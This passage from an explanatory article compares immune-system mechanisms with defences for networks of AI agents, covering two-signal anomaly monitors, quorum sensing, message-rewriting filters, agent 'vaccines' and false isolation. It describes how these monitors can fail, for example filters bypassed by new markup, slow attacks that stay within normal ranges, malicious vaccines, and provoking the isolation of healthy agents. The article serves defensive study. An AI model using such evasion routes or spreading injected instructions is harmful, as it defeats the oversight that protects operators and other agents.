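The software also records each agent's normal response times, vocabulary, confidence and errors, and looks for departures from them. It flags an agent only if there is a second signal besides the unusual behaviour, such as a failed test, confirmation from another check, a repeated anomaly or a report from a person. This rule is modelled on T cells, which also need two signals to respond.

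If each signal wrongly flags 5% of healthy agents and the errors are independent, both will flag the same healthy agent only 0.25% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 2.6%, and much of the benefit is lost. A repeated anomaly is hardly independent of the first. Requiring both signals also misses more infected agents. If each signal independently catches 90% of them, both will flag only 81%, which is too few to stop the outbreak in the earlier example with a one-round delay.

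Banu tested the monitor on simulated agents, each a set of numbers drawn from statistical distributions. It caught all the compromised agents and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the sound ones. In a version based on attack texts from AgentDojo, it again caught every compromised agent and flagged no sound ones. But the simulation created compromised agents by shifting the same measurements the monitor reads. The results show the program works as designed, and Banu does not present them as failure rates for real agents.

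A companion paper by Banu, *Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?* (2026), compares some of the biological methods with simpler ones. One biological method is quorum sensing, named after the way bacteria act together once enough of them have released a chemical signal. In the software, each agent's suspicions add to a total that fades over time, and the system responds when the total passes a threshold. With 40% of agents compromised, this method caught 71% to 87% of threats without a false positive. Neither majority voting nor independent detection combined that detection rate with zero false positives.

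These results are useful, but 40% is a very high share of compromised agents, and the method could behave differently when attackers are rare. Banu reports that, in companion tests, checks on stored state recovered corrupted data in every trial, while detection of injected instructions was precise but missed many attacks. The design seems more reliable at restoring a known good state than at recognising a bad message.

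### Where agents differ from bodies

A body can survive losing cells because it replaces them constantly and most cells in a tissue can do the same work as their neighbours. In the seven-agent laboratory, only Deng had the job of operating the robot, so quarantining Deng would have stopped the experiments. Banu addresses this problem with regeneration, in which a supervisor shuts down a failed agent and gives a summary of its memory to a replacement, so the new agent knows what has already failed. After an infection, however, the summary could carry the harmful instructions into the replacement.

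Self-recognition also depends on a fairly stable self. The body's own proteins change little over a lifetime, but an agent's normal work can change within a day, for example from reviewing contracts to writing software. Both designs therefore update their records of normal behaviour. Banu recommends doing this from time to time, especially after system updates, while Shen and colleagues' collection of harmless behaviour grows as the agent works. If an agent is already infected when the records are updated, the infected behaviour could be recorded as normal. Banu acknowledges a related risk, that a slow attack could stay within the normal range.

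"Self" also means something different for agents. An infected agent's thoughts are still its own output, so Banu's default setting protects the agent by departing from the immune analogy. It treats the agent's earlier reasoning as untrusted and does not let that reasoning authorise irreversible actions.

The innate immune system can detect microbes by molecules that they often have and human cells lack. By contrast, harmful messages between AI agents use the same language as sound ones. Shen and colleagues therefore put the defence inside the agent's reasoning, so that the agent can consider what a message means and how it fits the agent's goal. But a harmful message can also persuade the agent while the agent is interpreting it.

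Banu suggests another approach, based on prions, which are misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. Prions spread less easily between species because each species' proteins differ. The software equivalent is to rewrite messages between agents so that an injected instruction loses the form it relies on. Operon's filters remove code blocks and markers that imitate system messages, and standardise unusual characters. Banu notes that new types of markup could get past them. A polite request in plain English would need no markup, and the mind viruses kept spreading after agents had reworded them.

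Agents could install new defences in one another within seconds, which human immune systems do not normally do. Shen and colleagues warn that agents could also distribute malicious vaccines, and they rely on hardware identities, signatures and later checks to prevent this. A signature identifies a vaccine's sender but does not show whether the sender was infected at the time. A false cure in Cowpox could displace an image, while a malicious vaccine in this design could change how a model reasons. Receiving agents should therefore test each vaccine themselves before installing it, or accept vaccines only from a laboratory outside the network, as in IBM's later system.

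Animal populations survive new diseases partly because individuals differ, but thousands of agents may run the same model, so one attack can work on all of them. Banu recommends varied filters and several different models as checkers, but cites an older experiment in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Shen and colleagues add that widespread vaccination could push attackers to develop attacks that resist it, much as antibiotic use favours resistant bacteria.

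### Autoimmunity

In an autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks healthy tissue. The closest counterpart among agents is a defence that blocks or cuts off agents that are working properly. Shen and colleagues use the term in roughly this sense, while Banu applies it to groups of agents that build on a fact one of them invented.

A low Autoimmunity Rate can still cause a lot of disruption because it is measured per action rather than per agent. If an agent takes 50 harmless actions during a job and a vaccine wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions at random, the agent has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. At 5%, the chance is 92%. If a single alarm led to quarantine, the higher rate would cut off most uncompromised agents. This would add to the base-rate problem, which makes expulsions unreliable when few agents are compromised.

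Vaccines that each meet a limit can also exceed it together. Ten vaccines that each block a different 1% of harmless actions would block 10% in total. Shen and colleagues therefore require vaccines that change the model's weights to stay below the limit when combined.

They do not claim to have solved the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks, and they say there is no well-developed method for choosing the limit. Banu's two-signal rule and milder responses, such as temporarily removing one tool, are partial answers.

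An attacker could also provoke autoimmunity deliberately, by sending a healthy agent material that makes it behave oddly until the others isolate it. The active vaccines in the chemical laboratory would be fairly safe from this attack, because the planted warnings contained instructions to keep working and report anything unusual, but none to cut off the agent that had sent the suspicious message.
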